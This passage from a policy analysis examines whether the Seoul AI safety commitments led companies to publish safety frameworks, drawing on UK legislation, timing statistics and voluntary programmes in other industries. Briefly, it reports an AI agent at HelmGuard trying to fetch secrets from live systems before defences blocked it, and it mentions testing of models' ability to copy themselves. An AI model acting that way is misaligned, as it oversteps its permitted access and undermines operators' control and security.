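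John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS, thought the minister was overstating the law. A developer can lawfully train a model on its own or licensed material, and one that uses unlicensed material mainly risks a civil suit from the owners. Even if Narayan were right about copyright, a ban on training in Britain would not protect British customers from a dangerous model, because the companies that signed in Seoul train their models elsewhere and sell them in Britain.

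On 12 October Narayan announced a set of defensive measures and said that the government would "legislate wherever necessary". He also told developers, "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system" (Cabinet Office, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*, 2026). Sixteen companies had already promised this in May 2024, and had also promised to stop developing such a system. The minister did not mention the Commitments, which go further than his request.

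On 19 October, the UK government tabled an amendment on AI to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which updates security rules for essential services such as hospitals and energy suppliers. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the amendment is meant to help establish how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats, with details to follow in secondary legislation after consultation with industry.

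Commentators disagreed about how far the new powers would reach. Smith (2026) argued in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that the government could use them to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require tests and punish refusal. If a British energy company relied on an American model, for example, the model's developer could count as a critical supplier. Smith objected that parliament would have almost no time to examine such broad powers, and warned that regulation could delay access to models that Britain needs but doesn't make. She cited research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that 7% of releases reached Britain later than the United States or not at all.

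Miller, in *Cyber security*, thought the clause did too little. He described it as a power to gather information after an incident involving a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent. An agent at his company, HelmGuard, had tried to fetch secrets from live systems, but the firm's defences blocked it. He argued that reporting such a case would remain voluntary because no harm had followed. When Onwurah asked in the Commons for an example of what the clause would cover, the minister said he might have to write to her.

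Miller's firm works in AI security, so it may gain from stricter rules. But the two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Smith was describing the most that ministers might do with the power, and Miller the events that would trigger it. Much depends on the secondary legislation. On either account, the clause concerns the security of essential services and would not require a company to publish a framework or say how much risk it accepts.

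The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wanted a separate AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. Developers had told the committee that they would not release unsafe models, but it found that companies used different thresholds and judged their own compliance. According to a summary by the Society for Computers & Law, the committee proposed that ministers accountable to parliament should decide what risks society will accept, UK AISI should provide the technical evidence, and a new regulator should be able to pause high-risk training or prohibit a release. Companies would lose nearly every decision that the Commitments left to them.

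Prime Minister Andy Burnham preferred to start with an international agreement, and wanted to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. He had acknowledged that the existing approach might not always be sufficient as AI advances before he appeared at a parliamentary committee on 30 November 2026, according to Cyprus Mail's *Burnham to highlight ‘huge risks’ of frontier AI* (2026).

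10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, published the next day, sets out four aims for the compact. People should be able to tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check that developers are managing the risks, and the public should have confidence that AI is a force for good. The aim on independent checks is firmer than paragraph VIII of the Commitments, which lets a company say that no outsiders are involved. UK AISI was to publish details of new international standards for discussion before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

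He had spoken to Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis that weekend about the pace of progress. He asked AI companies to be transparent and offered them UK AISI's help with independent evaluation. He also announced a Cabinet committee on AI and promised to pass the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was still before parliament, but he did not announce a bill on frontier AI.

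## Would the frameworks have appeared without the two governments?

Three companies published frameworks before the Seoul summit, and seven other original signatories published their first afterwards. The governments' deadline almost certainly determined when most of those seven published, and for some it probably determined whether they published at all. But six companies that signed the same text produced nothing that METR counted as a framework, so the pledge can't have been enough on its own. Earlier AI pledges and voluntary programmes in other industries suggest that companies tend to keep promises that outsiders can check, or that they have some other reason to keep.

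### What each group of signatories shows

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each published a framework before the Commitments were signed, which shows that companies could write one without them. It is weaker evidence that companies would have done so without any government. Michelle Donelan asked companies for their safety policies in September 2023, the month Anthropic published its framework, and OpenAI published its own less than seven weeks after the Bletchley summit. Google DeepMind published four days before Google signed in Seoul, when it presumably knew what Google was about to promise. The Seoul summit may have sped up publication, although Google DeepMind had told the British government seven months earlier that it was preparing its approach. South Korea had no visible part in these first three frameworks, so any government influence on them came mainly from Britain.

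Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, Naver and xAI had no framework before Seoul and had one by the Paris summit. If the two governments caused any frameworks, it was most likely these. In *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (September 2024), Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung counted only four published frameworks, the three early ones and Magic's. (They did not mention Naver, which either published later or wrote something they didn't count.) About four companies had therefore adopted METR's idea in a year. At that pace, only one or two more would have published by the Paris summit, and it would have taken until the middle of 2026 for all seven to do so.

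That estimate is crude, because a practice can spread faster once well-known companies have adopted it. But it gives a rough idea of what might have happened without the summit, which a count of frameworks before and after Seoul does not.

Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai published nothing, and IBM and Samsung published documents about other things. All six had the same text and the same deadline as the companies that delivered. One difference is membership of the Frontier Model Forum. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded this industry body in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, according to Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*

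| Original sixteen | Published by 10 February 2025 | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| Forum members | 6 | 0 |
| Others | 4 (Cohere, G42, Naver, xAI) | 6 |

Forum membership may have helped, or the members may simply have been large developers that already had safety staff. Amazon and Meta joined in the same month as the Seoul summit, which makes it even harder to separate the forum's influence from the governments'.

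### The rush before the deadline

Six of the seven new frameworks appeared in roughly the last ten days before the Paris summit. Suppose that each of the six companies had been going to publish anyway, on a day picked at random from the 265 between the Seoul announcement and the summit. The chance that all six would have landed in the last ten days is:

(10 ÷ 265)⁶ ≈ 3 in a billion

The figure can't be taken literally, because the real companies watched one another and some of the dates are estimates, but it does rule out coincidence. It doesn't show whether the companies would have written frameworks without a deadline, since people also finish things at the last minute that they always meant to do.

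Another possible explanation is that the companies imitated one another. This would explain why most of the later frameworks use capability thresholds like those in the early ones, but it doesn't explain the timing well. OpenAI published three months after Anthropic, and Google DeepMind five months after OpenAI. A company that saw Meta's framework in early February could hardly have written its own from scratch within a week. Imitation would also have had to peak, by chance, on a date that the governments had announced nine months earlier.

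Customers may also have prompted some of the frameworks, particularly at Cohere, which sells to businesses and wrote a framework about business risks. But customers had no special reason to want one in the second week of February. IBM and Samsung also have many business customers, and neither wrote a framework for severe risks.

Companies also had new laws to prepare for, but these do not easily explain why they published frameworks in February 2025. The European Union's duties for powerful models were to apply from that August, and its code of practice was still being drafted. A company concerned only with Europe would have done better to wait for the finished code in July than to write a framework in February and then revise it. Mistral, which had the most direct exposure to European law, published nothing. Expectations of American federal rules were falling, and companies still published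 after President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI three weeks before the Paris summit.

Advice from METR and the Frontier Model Forum is harder to count as a separate cause, because some of it was a response to Seoul. Wang and colleagues report that the forum published technical reports partly to help companies comply with voluntary commitments, and that it described safety frameworks as the core of the Seoul pledge. METR would surely have kept promoting frameworks without Seoul. The advice made a framework easier to write, but it was available well before February, so it doesn't explain why so many companies finished at the same time.

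The companies themselves gave Seoul some credit. Cohere and IBM linked their documents to the Commitments, and Samsung linked its own to the separate business pledge. Amazon's researchers referred to commitments at the Paris summit, apparently confusing the deadline for the frameworks with the Seoul summit, where companies made the promise. These statements are good evidence that the companies had the summits in mind, but weaker evidence that the summits caused them to publish, since keeping a promise makes a company look better whether or not the promise changed its plans. None of the four said it would have published nothing without the promise.

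### Companies outside the pledge

The 2023 White House commitments allow a rough comparison. Sixteen companies signed them, ten of which also joined the Seoul Commitments, counting NVIDIA. METR's review of December 2025 shows how the two sets of companies differed:

| White House signatories | Framework in METR's review | No framework in METR's review |
|---|---|---|
| Joined the Seoul Commitments | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI | IBM, Inflection AI |
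| Did not join | None | Adobe, Apple, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI, Stability AI |

The gap between eight out of ten and none out of six overstates Seoul's effect. Three of the eight had published before the summit. Several of the six that stayed out are better known for software and data services than for leading general-purpose models, so they had less use for a framework on severe risks. The hosts presumably approached companies that seemed likely to need a framework, and companies willing to write one had less reason to refuse.

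DeepSeek is a better test because it does build leading models. It did not join the Seoul Commitments, but in December 2024 it and sixteen other Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu and ByteDance, signed AI safety commitments under a state-backed industry alliance. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, they promised to assess models before release, keep testing them throughout their life, and address vulnerabilities promptly. A new version in July 2025 added a promise to better assess how people might abuse AI in "frontier fields", and five more companies signed.

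Those promises resemble paragraph I of the Seoul text but do not appear to include a published framework with thresholds. DeepSeek, which did not sign the Seoul pledge, has reportedly tested whether its models can copy themselves or carry out cyber attacks, but it has not published the results. So it did some of the work that a framework describes without publishing a framework, which was the step for which the British and South Korean governments had set a deadline.

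That is not good evidence of the governments' influence, because the Chinese companies that did join Seoul behaved the same way. METR found no framework from Zhipu.ai, 01.AI or MiniMax. One reason may be that Chinese developers already answer to a regulator. Since August 2023, providers of public AI services that could influence public opinion have had to register their models and pass a security assessment before release. The rules mostly cover content and security rather than catastrophic risks, but a company that needs its own regulator's approval may see little point in publishing a policy for two foreign governments.

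Companies could adopt a safety framework without signing the Seoul commitments, but few did. In China, the non-profit Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a social enterprise, published a risk management framework in July 2025 for other developers to adopt. Neither organisation had signed in Seoul. The framework covers cyber attacks, biological threats and loss of control. Its "yellow lines" are early warnings, and its "red lines" mark unacceptable risk and can lead to restrictions on development or release. Magic also published its framework well before Britain listed it as a signatory.

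### How companies kept two earlier pledges

Three of the four developers that promised UK AISI early access to their models at Bletchley had reportedly yet to provide it almost six months later. That pledge had the same main sponsor as the Seoul commitments and, like them, no penalty for breaking it. Unlike the Seoul commitments, it didn't call for a public document, so outsiders could learn whether UK AISI had received a model only if the company or the institute told them.

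Access improved later. UK AISI received Gemini 3 and GPT-6 Astra before their release, though not Gemini 2.5 Pro. The Bletchley pledge may be part of the reason. UK AISI had also become better at testing by then, so companies had more to gain from giving it access.

The evidence on the White House commitments is much more systematic. Wang and colleagues broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text. One was whether a company had a programme for detecting insider threats. Two researchers separately scored all sixteen companies on every indicator, for 480 scores each. They agreed on 76% of them, and the whole team settled the rest. The scoring used only what companies had disclosed about themselves by 31 December 2024.

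The average company scored 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and Apple lowest, with 13%. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that signed that September. The early group's two extra months may have helped, although both groups had more than fifteen months before they were scored. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' business practices were already closer to the commitments.

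Scores also varied by subject, which bears on whether the pledge changed anything. All sixteen companies reported what their models could do, which they had a commercial reason to do anyway. Only OpenAI and Anthropic scored any points for sharing non-public information with the government. Protection of model weights had the lowest average score, and eleven companies scored zero on it. The study gives that average as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. If the other scores are correct, 17% must be the right figure, because the remaining five companies each earned at most two-thirds of the points, so the average could not exceed 21%.

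A company that scored zero may still have protected its weights, because most of the commitments did not require companies to publish anything, and some details of security are better kept secret. The highest scores can mislead too. Companies averaged 92% on labelling AI-generated audio and images, but half of them got the points automatically because they made no models that produced either.

Nine of the original sixteen Seoul signatories were in the study, and their scores match their later behaviour quite well:

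| Company | White House score | Safety framework |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | Before Seoul |
| Anthropic | 80% | Before Seoul |
| Google | 77% | Before Seoul |
| Microsoft | 73% | By the Paris summit |
| Amazon | 67% | By the Paris summit |
| Meta | 67% | By the Paris summit |
| IBM | 53% | None that METR counted |
| Cohere | 43% | By the Paris summit, without capability thresholds |
| Inflection AI | 37% | None |

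The scores use evidence from before February 2025, so the rush of new frameworks cannot have raised them. A company's general willingness to disclose its safety work seems to have affected how it responded to both pledges. This is a reason not to credit the Seoul commitments alone for the frameworks from Microsoft, Amazon and Meta.

The Seoul commitments had one design advantage over the White House commitments, which the White House set up no way of monitoring. In Seoul, each company agreed to publish a specific document by a specific date, so METR could count the results without the companies' help. Wang and colleagues recommend that future pledges also require a public report, perhaps six months after signing, on what each company has done, partly to find out whether the pledge changed the companies' behaviour.

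### Voluntary programmes in other industries

The American chemical industry began a programme called Responsible Care in October 1989, after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. The Chemical Manufacturers Association required its members to adopt more than a hundred management practices, but one of its board members called its approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Members chose their own targets for reducing pollution and reported on their own progress, and the association had expelled nobody for falling short.

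King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the programme reduced pollution. They used the emissions that 3,606 chemical facilities, belonging to about 1,500 firms, had reported to the US government between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each substance by toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. For each facility, they estimated how much a plant of that size and type would normally emit each year and subtracted this from its actual emissions. They then averaged the results for each firm and tested whether members of the programme improved faster than non-members.

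Members improved more slowly than non-members. When King and Lenox compared each firm only with its own record, to remove lasting differences between firms, the gap was no longer statistically significant. But few firms had joined or left during the period, so this second test relied on little evidence. King and Lenox were therefore cautious about concluding that the programme had done harm, and more confident that it had not helped.

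The chemical industry as a whole nearly halved its toxicity-weighted emissions over the period. Anyone who looked only at the members before and after 1989 might have called Responsible Care a success. The same mistake is possible with Seoul, because the number of frameworks rose after the summit, but interest in them was already growing when it took place.

King and Lenox contrast the chemical companies with American nuclear power operators, whose industry body has a much better reputation for improving safety. A government regulator backed that body. Twice the body gave the regulator its findings about a member, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. King and Lenox suggest that self-regulation may need "informed outsiders", people who can both judge a company's performance and make sure that a bad result has consequences.

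Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied when American industrial facilities under the Clean Air Act followed through on commitments to regulate themselves, using a sample from 1993 to 2003. Facilities were more likely to follow through when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and when they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of punishment. Those with a poor record of obeying the law were significantly less likely to follow through. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can be useful but cannot replace ordinary enforcement.

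Research in Europe gives the threat of legislation a larger role. Heritier and Eckert (2008), in *New Modes of Governance in the Shadow of Hierarchy*, examined voluntary environmental agreements in two industries. Companies became willing to regulate themselves when threatened with legislation. Once their agreement had prevented the law, the authorities supervised them only weakly, and differences in market incentives explained why one industry performed better than the other. *Self-Regulation by Associations. Collective Action Problems in European Environmental Regulation* also found that a regulatory threat mattered, but the evidence that campaigns by non-governmental organisations mattered was less clear.

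These results don't necessarily contradict Short and Toffel's finding about explicit threats, because Heritier and Eckert were explaining why an industry makes a promise, while Short and Toffel were explaining why a facility keeps one. A company that signs because a law is coming may lose interest when the law doesn't arrive, whereas one that signs because it partly agrees with the aim has a reason to continue.

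Threats don't always work even at the first stage. In a London School of Economics paper, Niclas Meyer describes a case in intermodal freight, which moves goods by a combination of ship, rail and road. The industry considered the European Commission's threat to legislate very credible, and public authorities had comparatively high control over the process, but self-regulation still failed to deliver what the theory predicted.

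### Seoul against those conditions

| What helps a voluntary programme | Did the Commitments have it? |
|---|---|
| Outsiders can measure performance | For publication, yes. For most safeguards, no |
| A regulator watches closely | No. UK AISI could test models only if companies agreed |
| Somebody can punish failure | Not under the Commitments |
| A law seems likely | In Europe it was certain. Britain had promised one, and the American federal government was retreating |
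| Companies promise without an explicit threat | Yes |
| Participants have a good record | Some did |

Publication was the only promise for which most of these conditions held, and keeping it took little effort. Based on the research, one would expect companies to do well on publication and much worse on safeguards that outsiders could not observe, which is roughly what happened. Ten of the sixteen companies published frameworks, but none of the frameworks clearly stated how much risk the company would accept.

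The retreat from promises to pause also resembles Heritier and Eckert's finding that control weakens after companies have made their agreement. When most of the companies published their frameworks in February 2025, the British government was still promising a binding law. By the time Anthropic dropped its promise a year later, no bill had appeared. But Anthropic's leaders blamed competition, which would have put pressure on the company with or without a bill, so the timing fits both explanations.

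The chemical industry's experience may also be too pessimistic a guide. Responsible Care had well over a hundred members, most of them unfamiliar to the public, so a weak company could hide among them. The Seoul Commitments had sixteen signatories, several of them among the most closely watched companies in the world. But King and Lenox could measure pollution in pounds, and no such unit exists for the chance that a model helps somebody make a weapon. Even a well-known AI company can therefore hide poor performance more easily than a chemical company could.

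### Produced, staged or spread?

G42 is the best evidence that the governments produced the frameworks. It did not belong to the Frontier Model Forum and had no framework before Seoul, yet in February 2025 it published one with thresholds and both kinds of halting condition. It is hard to think of another event that would have led it to do this then. But G42 is only one company, and it had expert help from SaferAI. Cohere wrote no capability thresholds and xAI wrote only provisional ones, so the governments obtained documents from them that offer limited protection.

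The timing of the new frameworks suggests that the summits did more than give companies a platform for things they were doing anyway. Six companies, in three countries, published their first frameworks within about ten days of each other. Without the summits' influence, publication should have been spread over the year. The view that the governments merely staged an industry initiative does explain the origin of the frameworks well. The strongest ones needed no summit, since Anthropic and OpenAI, which scored highest in SaferAI's study, had both published theirs in 2023. Companies also kept control of every important decision, and those that broke the promise faced nothing worse than poor ratings from campaigners.

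The third possibility is that the governments spread an existing practice by making what three developers had already done an expectation for the others. This fits both the early frameworks and the rush before the Paris summit. It also fits the fact that some companies never delivered, because an expectation without a penalty will persuade only some companies.

The best argument that the frameworks would have appeared anyway is that the practice was already spreading. Microsoft, Amazon and Meta belonged to the same forum as the early adopters, and Magic published its framework before the deadline. California's SB 53 would also have required the largest developers to publish frameworks by January 2026. For those companies, the governments might have brought publication forward by no more than eleven months.

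That reply assumes that California would have passed the same law without the Seoul commitments. Its legislators would have found it harder to call publishing frameworks an industry standard if only four or five had been published, and the law might have come later or required less.

The eleven-month limit also leaves out smaller developers and those based abroad. SB 53's size limits may well exclude Cohere, G42 and Naver. Without the Commitments, these three are the companies most likely to have published nothing. Of their frameworks, only G42's has capability thresholds.
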